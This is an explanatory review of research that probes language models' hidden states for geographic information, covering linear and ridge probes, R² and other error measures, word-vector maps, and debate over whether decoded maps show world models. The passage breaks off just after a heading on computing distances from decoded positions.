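# Probes and representational similarity analysis for spatial and geographic information in language models

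## What are hidden states and probes, and why test them with geography?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Inside the network, each piece of text is represented as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small statistical models, called probes, to find out what information these lists contain. Place names suit this method well. A researcher runs the names of several thousand cities through the network, records the hidden states, and tests whether a probe can predict each city's location from them. Often it can, at least roughly. Researchers disagree about what that success means, and the question predates today's language models.

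### From "Lyon" to a hidden state

Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024). "Paris" is usually a single token. "Lyon" may be too, or it may be split into pieces such as "Ly" and "on". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tokenized a large collection of names of places and historical figures with the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that 97% were split into more than one token, with a median of three.

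The network looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, the same list wherever the token occurs. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from 2023 on which much of this research relies, the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + a + m

Here a comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that uses only this token's numbers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer. If "Lyon" is split into two tokens, Llama-2-7B produces 64 hidden states for it, 32 per token, and a researcher has to choose which to examine.

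Most studies use the hidden state of a place name's last token, because that is the first position where the model has the whole name. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. If "Lyon" is split into "Ly" and "on", the hidden state of "Ly" cannot be affected by the "on" that follows, and the name could still turn out to be "Lyme".

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama-2-7B normally holds as one token, split them artificially ("poor" into "po" and "or"), and measured how closely the second piece's hidden state matched the intact word's near the end of the network. Some splits produced a close match and others failed. When a successful and a failed split differed in their first piece, copying one early layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them.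 When they differed only in the second piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the MLP's output closed 53%. So attention brings the earlier piece forward, and the MLP combines it with the local one. This happened within the first 6–30% of the layers in the twelve models they tested. The experiment excluded words with no single-token form, including most place names, so applying the result to "Lyon" is an inference, though a reasonable one.

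Information about a name builds up at its last token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) mapped each hidden state to its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items and counted how many were related to the subject of the sentence. At the subject's last token, the related share rose through the layers to nearly half, well above the other positions checked.

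However, the hidden state of a name's last token does not hold everything about the name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tested whether a model could write out a whole name from that hidden state alone. The best models succeeded for up to 65% of names, compared with 93% for the best model when it could also look back at the sentence. This may matter little for geography, since a hidden state can carry a location without carrying the spelling. Some researchers instead average the hidden states of all the name's tokens, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) did.

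### What a probe does

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup. The original model f turns an input x into a hidden state f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that hidden state to a property z. In geographic work, x is a place name and z is its latitude and longitude. The original model stays frozen throughout. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studies image recognition, compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.

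A linear probe predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, latitude and longitude together take 8,194 fitted values. A nonlinear probe can follow curves as well. The usual choice is a neural network with one hidden layer:

ŷ = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The table of weights W₁ turns h into a new set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero, and W₂ takes weighted sums of the results. Without ReLU, the two steps would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the probe could fit only linear relationships. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses 256 intermediate sums, which means fitting more than a million weights for Llama-2-7B.

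Probes of either size can memorise their training data. A linear probe with 4,097 adjustable values per coordinate will usually reproduce the latitudes of a thousand cities exactly, even if the latitudes are made up. Researchers therefore fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on the rest. Liétard and colleagues, for example, trained on a random 80% of their 3,527 cities and tested on the other 20%. A property is decodable if the probe predicts it for examples outside its training data. This does not show whether the language model itself uses the property, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own probes.

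A bigger probe would predict better than a linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum, but a linear probe's success is more informative because the language model has to do more of the computation. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the computer file. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to run. Similarly, a later layer of a network cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, but it can rearrange that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. This is why linear probes did better with depth in their image networks. In the geographic case, the name "Lyon" is already enough to find the city in an atlas, and a large enough probe could learn the locations of places itself.

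### Scoring the predictions

The standard score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

Take five American cities with their real latitudes, rounded to whole degrees, and a set of invented predictions. The mean latitude is 38.

| City | True latitude | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
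|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 45 | 43 | 4 | 49 |
| Chicago | 42 | 43 | 1 | 16 |
| Washington | 39 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Atlanta | 34 | 37 | 9 | 16 |
| Houston | 30 | 32 | 4 | 64 |
| Sum | | | 27 | 146 |

R² is 1 − 27/146, or 0.82. A probe that always answered 38 would score 0. A probe that placed every city exactly ten degrees too far north would get the order and spacing of the cities right, but its squared errors would add up to 500 and its R² would be −2.4. Barenholtz got negative scores for every model when the test places were on a continent missing from the probe's training data.

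R² also depends on how spread out the places are. Errors of the same size on five places between Oslo and Cape Town would give an R² above 0.99, so predictions can have a high R² for the whole world and still look poor on a map of one country.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between the hidden states of every pair of places and correlates these distances with the distances between the places on Earth. RSA fits no weights, so it cannot learn geography from training labels, as a probe can.

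### Why geography makes a good test

Many probing studies deal with grammar, where the labels come from an annotation scheme and take only a few values. Location, by contrast, has an undisputed right answer and varies continuously, so a probe's error can be measured in kilometres.

Liétard and colleagues were also interested in geography because locations constrain one another. If you know where Paris and Berlin are, and how far Rome is from each, there are few places Rome could be. Most probes instead test local relations, such as whether a given person is a writer, and a model can get many of these right without any overall picture. The study's local test, whether two countries share a border, was too easy to tell the models apart. Probes passed it with over 80% accuracy for every model, including the weakest, while predictions of coordinates from the same models were off by 2,500 to 5,000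 km on average.

The other attraction is that a model trained only on text has never seen a map. It will have met some coordinates written out in digits, and sentences that place one town south of another, but most of the geographic signal in text is indirect. Copenhagen and Malmö, to take an example from Liétard and colleagues, are in different countries, and people keep writing about the bridge between them. Other cities share the name of a municipality or suffered in the same flood. Whether thousands of such hints add up to a map is an empirical question. (For newer models that also train on images the argument is weaker, since some of those images are presumably maps.)

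### Maps from word counts

Researchers showed that text carries geographic information well before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied Latent Semantic Analysis to samples from three American newspapers. This technique condenses counts of which words occur in which paragraphs into 300 numbers per word. They computed the similarity between these numbers for every pair of 50 large US cities, then used a scaling algorithm to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The resulting layouts correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These correlations are modest, but the procedure used no true coordinates. For the same reason, it recovered only relative positions and could not tell north from south.

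Louwerse and Zwaan worried that newspaper text had inflated their results. Articles often open with a city followed by its state, so Memphis and Nashville would look similar because they share "TN". The researchers repeated the analysis using simple counts of how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion-word corpus, and got a correlation of 0.32.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained a regression model on known facts about countries and cities, using static word vectors as input. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that appear near it. Their vectors came from Word2Vec, a method that trains a model to predict a word's neighbours. Belinkov counts this among the first probing studies. When tested on facts about countries and cities that were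 absent from its training data, the regression model predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical facts. Distances computed from the predicted coordinates correlated with true distances at 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. Raw similarity between the word vectors did much worse, at about 0.45 and 0.36, so training on known coordinates helped considerably.

The model predicted telephone calling codes well, because these follow world regions, but did worse than a constant guess on ISO numeric country codes, which don't follow anything people write about. It also placed Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius. Gupta and colleagues suspected a cultural effect, in which the model places lesser-known islands closer to the most famous beautiful ones. One would expect this kind of error from a map based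 on how people talk about places.

In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a benchmark. They fitted a linear map from the word vectors of 124 cities to points on a globe, then tested it on another 316 cities. Using a globe avoids the jump in longitude at the 180th meridian. Random vectors missed by about 10,000 km on average, the same as placing the cities on the globe at random. Every real set of vectors did far better, and the best, again from Latent Semantic Analysis, missed by 1,437 km. Many of the worst errors were for cities that share a name with someone more famous, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor). Konkol and colleagues concluded that word vectors capture nontrivial knowledge about the world as well as similarity between words.

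### A map of the world or a record of word use?

The world map that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from Llama-2 in 2023 was not itself new, and *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter review of their work, judged the result "on the whole, not very" surprising. The work drew attention for its interpretation. Gurnee and Tegmark compared two hypotheses: that language models absorb a huge collection of correlations with no coherent model behind them, or that in compressing their training text they arrive at a compact model of the process that produced it, a "world model". They took their probes as evidence for the second, but granted that a static map is at most an ingredient of such a model.

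Barenholtz disputes the inference. Places in one region share vocabulary for language, weather and institutions, so a network that uses word associations well will give them similar hidden states, and a probe can turn this similarity into coordinates whether or not the network contains anything like a map. Probes can also recover much of the same information from static word vectors, which come from such associations alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing map-like geometry to simple correlations between words in the training text, with proofs for word vectors and supporting experiments on larger models. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy on unseen places cannot show whether language models have world models.

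The two readings overlap. Words for neighbouring places occur together because the places are neighbours, so a sufficiently rich record of word use would itself contain much of the map. The readings predict different results in harder cases. Towns within one country share most of their associations, so word co-occurrence gives little information about which lies further north, but a real map should show it. A map should also help a probe locate places on a continent left out of its training data, or a place whose described position contradicts what its name suggests. And if the language model relies on its map, then changing the relevant part of a hidden state should change what the model writes about the place.

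## How does a linear probe recover the coordinates of places?

Most later work either copies or disputes the procedure that Gurnee and Tegmark used on Llama-2 and Pythia. Each step involves choices that affect the final score, starting with which places to include.

### Three sets of places

The world set has 39,585 names from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. It covers towns and cities, natural features such as the Caspian Sea, and structures such as St. Peter's Basilica. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, to leave out those that are probably absent from a model's training data.

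The United States set has 29,997 names and adds counties, zip codes and colleges. Many American places share a name (there are 31 Washington Counties), so the researchers removed duplicate names of cities and counties unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest. The New York City set has 19,838 names, few of them famous, from a list kept by the city government. Most are schools, places of worship, transport sites and public housing.

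The world set leans towards English-speaking countries because it uses English Wikipedia. For example, it has more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. About a quarter of the names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. But "Iowa's" is still in the input, and attention can carry it forward to the last token. For these places, the model needs only to have learned where the state or province is.

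### Fitting the probe

Researchers run each place name through the model, alone or after a short prompt, and save the hidden state of the name's last token after every layer. For Llama-2-7B and the world set, each layer gives a table A with 39,585 rows, one per place, and 4,096 columns. A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The researchers train a separate probe for each layer.

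The fitting method is ridge regression, which looks for the weights W that make this sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts. The best weights follow from a formula, with no trial and error:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

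The regression includes the penalty because many entries of a hidden state are correlated. Without it, the regression can give one entry a large positive weight and a similar entry a large negative weight, just because that combination happens to fit the training places.

For example, suppose that hidden states have only two entries and that the training set is Oslo, Prague and Madrid, at about 60, 50 and 40 degrees north. Their mean latitude, 50, becomes the probe's constant, so the weights have to account only for the differences from it. The hidden states below are invented, with the mean of each column already subtracted.

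| City | h₁ | h₂ | Latitude minus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Prague | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Madrid | −3 | −3 | −10 |

AᵀA contains the products of the columns with each other. Each column multiplied by itself gives 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and the two columns multiplied together give 2 + 2 + 9 = 13. AᵀY contains the products with the latitudes: 20 + 0 + 30 = 50 for h₁, and 10 + 0 + 30 = 40 for h₂. The formula then comes down to two equations:

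(14 + λ)w₁ + 13w₂ = 50

13w₁ + (14 + λ)w₂ = 40

With λ = 0, the solution is w₁ = 6.67 and w₂ = −3.33, and the probe reproduces all three latitudes exactly. But the weights have opposite signs, although both entries are high in the north and low in the south. With λ = 3 the solution is w₁ = 2.75 and w₂ = 0.25. Now take two cities that were not in the training set, Copenhagen with the hidden state (2, 2) and Milan with (−1, −2):

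| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Copenhagen (true 56) | Milan (true 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | −3.33 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 53.2 | 47.8 |

The moderate penalty worsens the fit to the training cities (Oslo comes out at 55.8) but improves the predictions for the new cities. A heavy penalty pulls all the predictions towards the mean. For longitude, only the right-hand sides of the equations change.

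Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate λ, this method fits the probe on all training places but one, predicts the missing place, and repeats this for every place. It then keeps the λ with the smallest total error. For ridge regression, an algebraic shortcut gives all of these errors for a given λ from a single fit. The final score is computed on the 20% of places held out from fitting.

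Barenholtz repeated the experiment on the same places and the same split, trying 29 values of λ between 0.01 and 100,000. He picked the layer using only training data, to avoid choosing one that happened to suit the test places. His probe on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.87, against the published 0.88, so he reproduced the basic result.

### How a high R² can hide large errors

In the same rerun, on about 6,000 test places, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude. The median error was 758 km, roughly the distance from Vienna to Rome.

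The two figures are compatible because an R² of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the squared variation unexplained. The square root of a tenth is about 0.32, so the typical error is about a third of the typical distance of a place from the mean position, which is a long way when the places cover the whole world. Barenholtz also scored a predictor that gives every place the average position of its true country, and it reached an R² of about 0.96. A probe can therefore get a very good R² by sorting places into the right countries, without capturing where they lie within them.

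For New York, by contrast, a probe can have a low R² and still make small errors in kilometres. The city spans only a few tens of kilometres, so always predicting its centre would give an R² of zero but still be far closer than the world probe usually is. A low R² for New York means that the probe fails at a much finer task, locating places within a single city.

Measuring error in kilometres has its own drawback. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500 km error is serious on the East Coast of the United States but minor in Siberia. They therefore also report proximity error, which accounts for how crowded a region is. If the probe puts Milan 300 km from its true position, and its predictions for 7% of places land closer than that to the real Milan, the proximity error for Milan is 0.07. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

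Their third measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the places. For the five American cities in the earlier R² example, it is 0.87 rather than 1, mainly because the predictions put Atlanta north of Washington. If a probe placed every city ten degrees too far north, the rank correlation would be 1 even though the R² would be −2.4. A high rank correlation with a poor R² suggests that the order of places can be recovered from the hidden states, but that the probe has not found the right scale or starting point.

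### Layers and model size

In all the models, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better. These are Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for linear probes at 60% of the model's depth:

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

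Nonlinear probes scored about the same as linear ones. A tenfold increase in model size added 0.03 to the score for the world, where there was little room to improve, and 0.14 to the score for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

Barenholtz also probed Llama-2-7B's embedding of a name's last token, before any layer had processed it, and got 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Presumably endings such as "County" or "-shire" already point to a region. The scores then rise through the layers, which is consistent with what is known about attention bringing information from a name's earlier tokens to its last one.

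The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the reason is the amount of training text, which was about 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama-2. Size alone cannot explain the gap, since the largest Pythia model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters and the smallest Llama-2 has 7 billion.

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) applied the same type of probe to the same world places in a wide range of mostly smaller models. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed the hidden state of the name's last token. The continents were roughly visible in the probe's predictions even for the smallest models, and R² rose consistently with model size in every family. But BERT-Large, a 2018 model with 336 million parameters that reads text in both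 directions, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. Two multilingual families did somewhat worse than comparable models, although their training text was presumably more varied geographically.

Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues tested whether this explained their result by joining each hidden state to a copy of itself. The probes did slightly worse, and they concluded that length alone was not the cause. But the test could hardly have come out otherwise, because ridge regression splits each weight evenly between identical copies, which gives the same result as using one copy with half the penalty. Barenholtz used a better test, compressing the hidden states of every model to 300 numbers so that every probe had the same number of weights. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 and 0.87 for the two coordinates, against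 0.74 and 0.78 for Pythia-2.8B, so its advantage comes from the content of its hidden states rather than their length.

### Why a weighted sum can be enough

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives a reason why a weighted sum can recover latitude and longitude, at least from word vectors. It assumes that how often two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places. The main directions in which their vectors vary, called principal components, then follow waves across the map. The strongest component changes slowly, say from one side of the region to the other, and weaker ones change faster. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers found such slow waves in word vectors and also in the hidden states of a large language model.

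A probe can add waves together until they approximate the coordinate itself. Take longitude, written as x in radians from −π to π:

x = 2(sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …)

If places lie evenly around the globe, a probe using only the first wave reaches an R² of 0.61. With three waves it reaches 0.83, and with ten, 0.94. Later waves add less because they supply only fine detail. The proof implies that on a two-dimensional map, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of components, so halving the error takes about four times as many components. This would explain why a probe easily recovers the rough layout of the world but still misses by hundreds of kilometres.

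The waves work worst at the 180th meridian, as do probes that predict raw latitude and longitude. If a probe places a location in Fiji at 179 degrees west instead of 179 degrees east, the error counts as 358 degrees, although the two points are only about 200 km apart.

### Prompts, stray words and capital letters

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a question about location would make the coordinates easier to recover. Asking "What is the latitude and longitude of" a place gave about the same R² as the bare name, and so did a hint that the place was in the United States or in New York. This fits their intuition that a model has to prepare, at any name, for whatever question might follow. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name reduced R² more than they had expected. Writing the name in capitals also reduced it, but by less, probably because capitals break the name into unfamiliar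 pieces that the early layers fail to combine.

*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) studies French towns using 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Part of the study measures the accuracy of the coordinates that the models write out as text. The best model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, was off by 87 km on average. These written answers are an imperfect guide, because several models dropped the minus sign from western longitudes, which put towns in Brittany on the wrong side of the Greenwich meridian, and many small models did not give usable coordinates.

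Decoupes and Guille probed the final-layer hidden state of the last token in each town's name. They fitted a ridge regression to predict coordinates from these states, using 100 of the 1,000 most populous towns, and tested it on the other 900. Predictions improved greatly when a question came before the name. A request for coordinates usually worked best, particularly in French.

The two findings may not conflict. The final layer determines a model's next word, and the word after a bare name need not relate to geography. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison uses earlier layers. French town names are also more ambiguous than most (Nancy and Tours are both among the larger towns), and asking about "the city of" Nancy removes the ambiguity. Neither study tested these explanations.

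### From cities to landmarks

A probe's weights for latitude might combine unrelated parts, one that works for cities and another that works for lakes. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left all places of one type out of the training set and then tested the probe on that type. They did this only for types that were not the majority, so in the world set the probe always trained on cities and towns. For Llama-2-70B, the average proximity error on the omitted types rose from 0.113 to 0.147 in the world set, from 0.173 to 0.203 in the United States and from 0.266 to 0.322 in New York. The 7B model's error on the world set rose by a similar amount, from 0.120 to 0.151.

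These losses are small compared with the 0.5 of random guessing. The information the probe reads for cities is also present for landmarks, so the hidden states do not encode the two separately. But this shared information may not be a position. The hidden states for a Finnish lake and a Finnish town could both simply mark them as Finnish, and a probe trained on the town would then place the lake in Finland too. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out whole countries, with mixed results.

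### Whose places come out right

Accuracy varies widely by region. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Godey and colleagues found the largest errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and the smallest around the latitudes of North America and Europe. Some of Oceania's error may come from the jump in longitude at the 180th meridian, since they scored squared errors in degrees. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink noticeably.

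Godey and colleagues summarised the inequality between countries' errors with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It compares the average difference between two countries' errors with the average error. The coefficient rose with model size, and they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. However, the coefficient is a relative measure. If one country's error falls from 10 to 4 and another's from 20 to 12, the gap between them narrows, but the coefficient rises because the second error is now three times the first instead of twice. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that well-covered countries benefit proportionally more from larger models.

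To look for a cause, they counted country names in a sample of 3.5 million documents from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. They did not count the names of the places themselves, because a search for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would mostly find the English word. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries that were named more often, but this correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. A place's population did not correlate with the error.

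### Instruction tuning and quantization

Gurnee and Tegmark probed base models, which are trained only to continue text. Chat models are trained further to follow instructions, and many users run them in quantized form, with each parameter stored in fewer bits to save memory. Decoupes and Guille compared these variants.

In the Llama family, a linear probe recovered coordinates better from the base models than from the instruction-tuned ones. For Mistral and Qwen, they found no significant difference, except in the first version of Mistral's 7B model, and later versions closed that gap. The hidden-state evidence for their general advice to avoid instruction-tuned models for geographic information therefore comes mostly from Llama. They suggest that instruction tuning may have displaced some geographic information, or may have left it in a form that a linear probe no longer picks up. Distinguishing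 between these explanations would require a nonlinear probe, which they did not run.

Quantizing the parameters from 16 bits to 4 made the probes consistently worse. Probes on the 4-bit versions of the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the Qwen model with 72 billion did no better than probes on 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and sometimes did worse. The researchers' hardware could not hold the two largest models in 16 bits, so they could not directly measure how much quantization hurt those models. They tested only one compression method.

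These probes also depend heavily on the penalty, because they train on just 100 towns while each hidden state has thousands of entries. Their scores measure how easily a probe can learn to recover coordinates from a few examples, so a model could score badly and still contain the geographic information.

### Spatial patterns without a probe

A coordinate probe finds only what resembles a coordinate. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2026), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, consider this too narrow and use a standard tool of spatial analysis instead. They took place names from the United Kingdom (6,294), Italy (9,959) and four north-eastern US states (4,090), and recorded the numbers inside an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters at an early, a middle and a late layer. They took these numbers after the attention step and before the MLP,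 and averaged them over all the tokens of the input. Then they asked of each of the 4,096 entries whether neighbouring places had similar values. The measure is Moran's I:

I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) · Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the entry's value for place i, x̄ is its mean over all n places, and wᵢⱼ is positive when places i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise. The calculation involves no training on coordinates, and its result is near 0 when values are scattered at random and approaches 1 when neighbours have similar values.

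Of the 12,288 entries in the three layers, 1,841, or 15%, had a Moran's I of at least 0.3 and passed the significance test. Part of this comes from the wording of the inputs. Each place name was followed by its province, state or UK country, to avoid confusing Verona in Italy with Verona in New Jersey, so neighbouring places often shared some words. Shared words don't fully explain other patterns. Some entries rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the inputs named only the place and its province. One entry had low values for London, Birmingham, Manchester, New York City and Philadelphia and high values in East Anglia. It seems to reflect how urban a place is more than where it lies, so a probe for latitude would miss it.

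Single entries usually mixed several unrelated regions. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to separate such mixtures into many features, each with one meaning. One feature was high across southern Italy and low everywhere else. Only 67 of the 32,768 features had a clear spatial pattern, which they take as a sign that geographic information is sparse and spread out. But 99.5% of the features were zero for every place name, so 67 is a large share of the roughly 150 that were ever active. The low percentage probably reflects the autoencoder more than the language model.

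### Models released since 2025

Few researchers have run linear probes for place names on recent models. The newest model in the French study is Mistral Small, from January 2025. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered some geographic order from commercial embedding models, whose hidden states are not public. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, they projected the models' output vectors onto an axis between chosen examples, without training a probe.

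*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for 2025 and 2026 models. It uses gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and descriptions of locations within Los Angeles and London taken from Airbnb listings. Without further training, the models could hardly describe the surroundings of a given point. On measures of similarity to the real description, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than a description drawn at random from the data, and Gemma-4-12B did slightly better.

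Chu and colleagues then trained the models on the listings and fitted nonlinear probes to the hidden states for Los Angeles. The probes predicted coordinates with lower error for the trained versions than for the untrained ones in every case. Some versions were trained on text that included the coordinates as digits, while others received the location only as a continuous numerical encoding. The second kind often gave equal or better probe results, so the models had not merely memorised pairs of descriptions and digits. The experiment concerns neighbourhoods and specially trained models, so it does not show whether the newer models start with a better map of the world than Llama-2 had.

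## How can distances between places be read from hidden states?

A coordinate probe predicts a position for each place, but a researcher may want the distance between two places. How well a probe recovers that distance depends heavily on its training target. Latitude and longitude, the obvious targets, represent distances on a round planet poorly.

### Degrees and kilometres

Besides the jump at the 180th meridian, another problem is that a degree of longitude spans 111 km at the equator, 56 km at 60° north and zero at the pole. A probe error of ten degrees of longitude is about 1,110 km in Quito but 230 km in Longyearbyen, on Svalbard, and ridge regression on degrees penalises both equally.

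The haversine formula gives the true distance along the surface of a sphere. For two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂:

a = sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2)

d = 2R · arcsin(√a)

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The Earth is slightly flattened, so the result can be off by around half a percent, which is negligible compared with probe errors.

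Helsinki (60° N, 25° E) and Anchorage (61° N, 150° W) differ by 1 degree of latitude and 175 degrees of longitude. In the haversine formula, the first term of a is almost zero and the second is 0.5 × 0.485 × 0.998, so a is 0.242 and the distance is about 6,550 km, on a path that passes close to the North Pole. Treating degrees as equal units on a flat grid gives about 19,500 km, about three times the correct distance.

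Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes to output latitude and longitude by minimising the haversine distance between the predicted and true locations.

### Three coordinates on a globe

The alternative is to change the target. Any point on a sphere of radius 1 has three coordinates:

x = cos φ · cos λ, y = cos φ · sin λ, z = sin φ

The x axis comes out of the globe in the Gulf of Guinea, the y axis in the Indian Ocean and the z axis at the North Pole. In these coordinates, two points in Fiji at 179° east and 179° west differ only in y, by 0.03 of the Earth's radius, or about 210 km. *CartoVec* (2026), which trains a network to turn coordinates into general-purpose descriptions of locations, uses the same conversion because longitude jumps at the 180th meridian and is undefined at the poles.

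The straight-line distance between two such points runs through the Earth. Helsinki is at (0.45, 0.21, 0.87) and Anchorage at (−0.42, −0.24, 0.87), which are 0.98 radii apart, or about 6,270 km. The surface distance for a straight-line distance c is 2R · arcsin(c/2R), which again gives 6,550 km here. For places a few hundred kilometres apart, the two distances are almost the same.

In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted a linear probe to predict places' x, y and z coordinates from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The inputs were the names of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, without any prompt, and the probe used the last token's hidden state 70% of the way through the model. For the 20% of places held out from training, the predicted points were on average 535 miles (861 km) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

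That figure leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country, and these are presumably the places it would have located worst. The figure is a mean, which a few very large misses can raise, so it is not directly comparable with Barenholtz's median error for Llama-2-7B. Part of the error may also be in depth, since a linear probe can place Milan inside the Earth or above it.

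The post is about whether language models use globe coordinates (x, y and z) as well as flat map coordinates (latitude and longitude). A linear probe's good score on x, y and z cannot settle this, because a probe could score well on either kind of coordinates even if the hidden states encoded only a place's country. The score is evidence against the idea that the hidden states contain only the two flat coordinates. For places spread evenly around the equator, x is the cosine of longitude, which has zero correlation with longitude, so a linear probe could not predict one from the other.

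Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the night sky to test more directly whether models represent positions on a sphere or a flat chart. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), they put 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Crab Nebula, each into 25 unfinished sentences like "the closest constellation to X is". They ran these through seven open models with between 32 and 235 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state of the last token. They then predicted each object's position on a sphere using a linear regression on the eight strongest principal components, trained on all the other objects.

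In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. An error of 12 degrees would be about 1,330 km on the Earth's surface and is roughly the radius of a constellation in the sky.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich then estimated how much each dimension of the sphere and of a flat chart contributed to the distances between hidden states. The sphere fitted better than the chart, whose longitude-like dimension has a jump and got a weight of zero or below.

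The pattern was much weaker, however, with general prompts such as "X is known for", and it dropped out of the top eight components. The other prompts ask for a neighbour, so the hidden state may reflect which names are likely to come next, and stars in the same part of the sky share many of those names. The researchers leave open how far such associations in text explain the result. They also found that the probe greatly understates the models' knowledge of the sky. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, had the worst probe scores but placed over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for their coordinates.

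### Computing the distance from two decoded positions

The simplest way to get a distance is to decode both places and calculate it:

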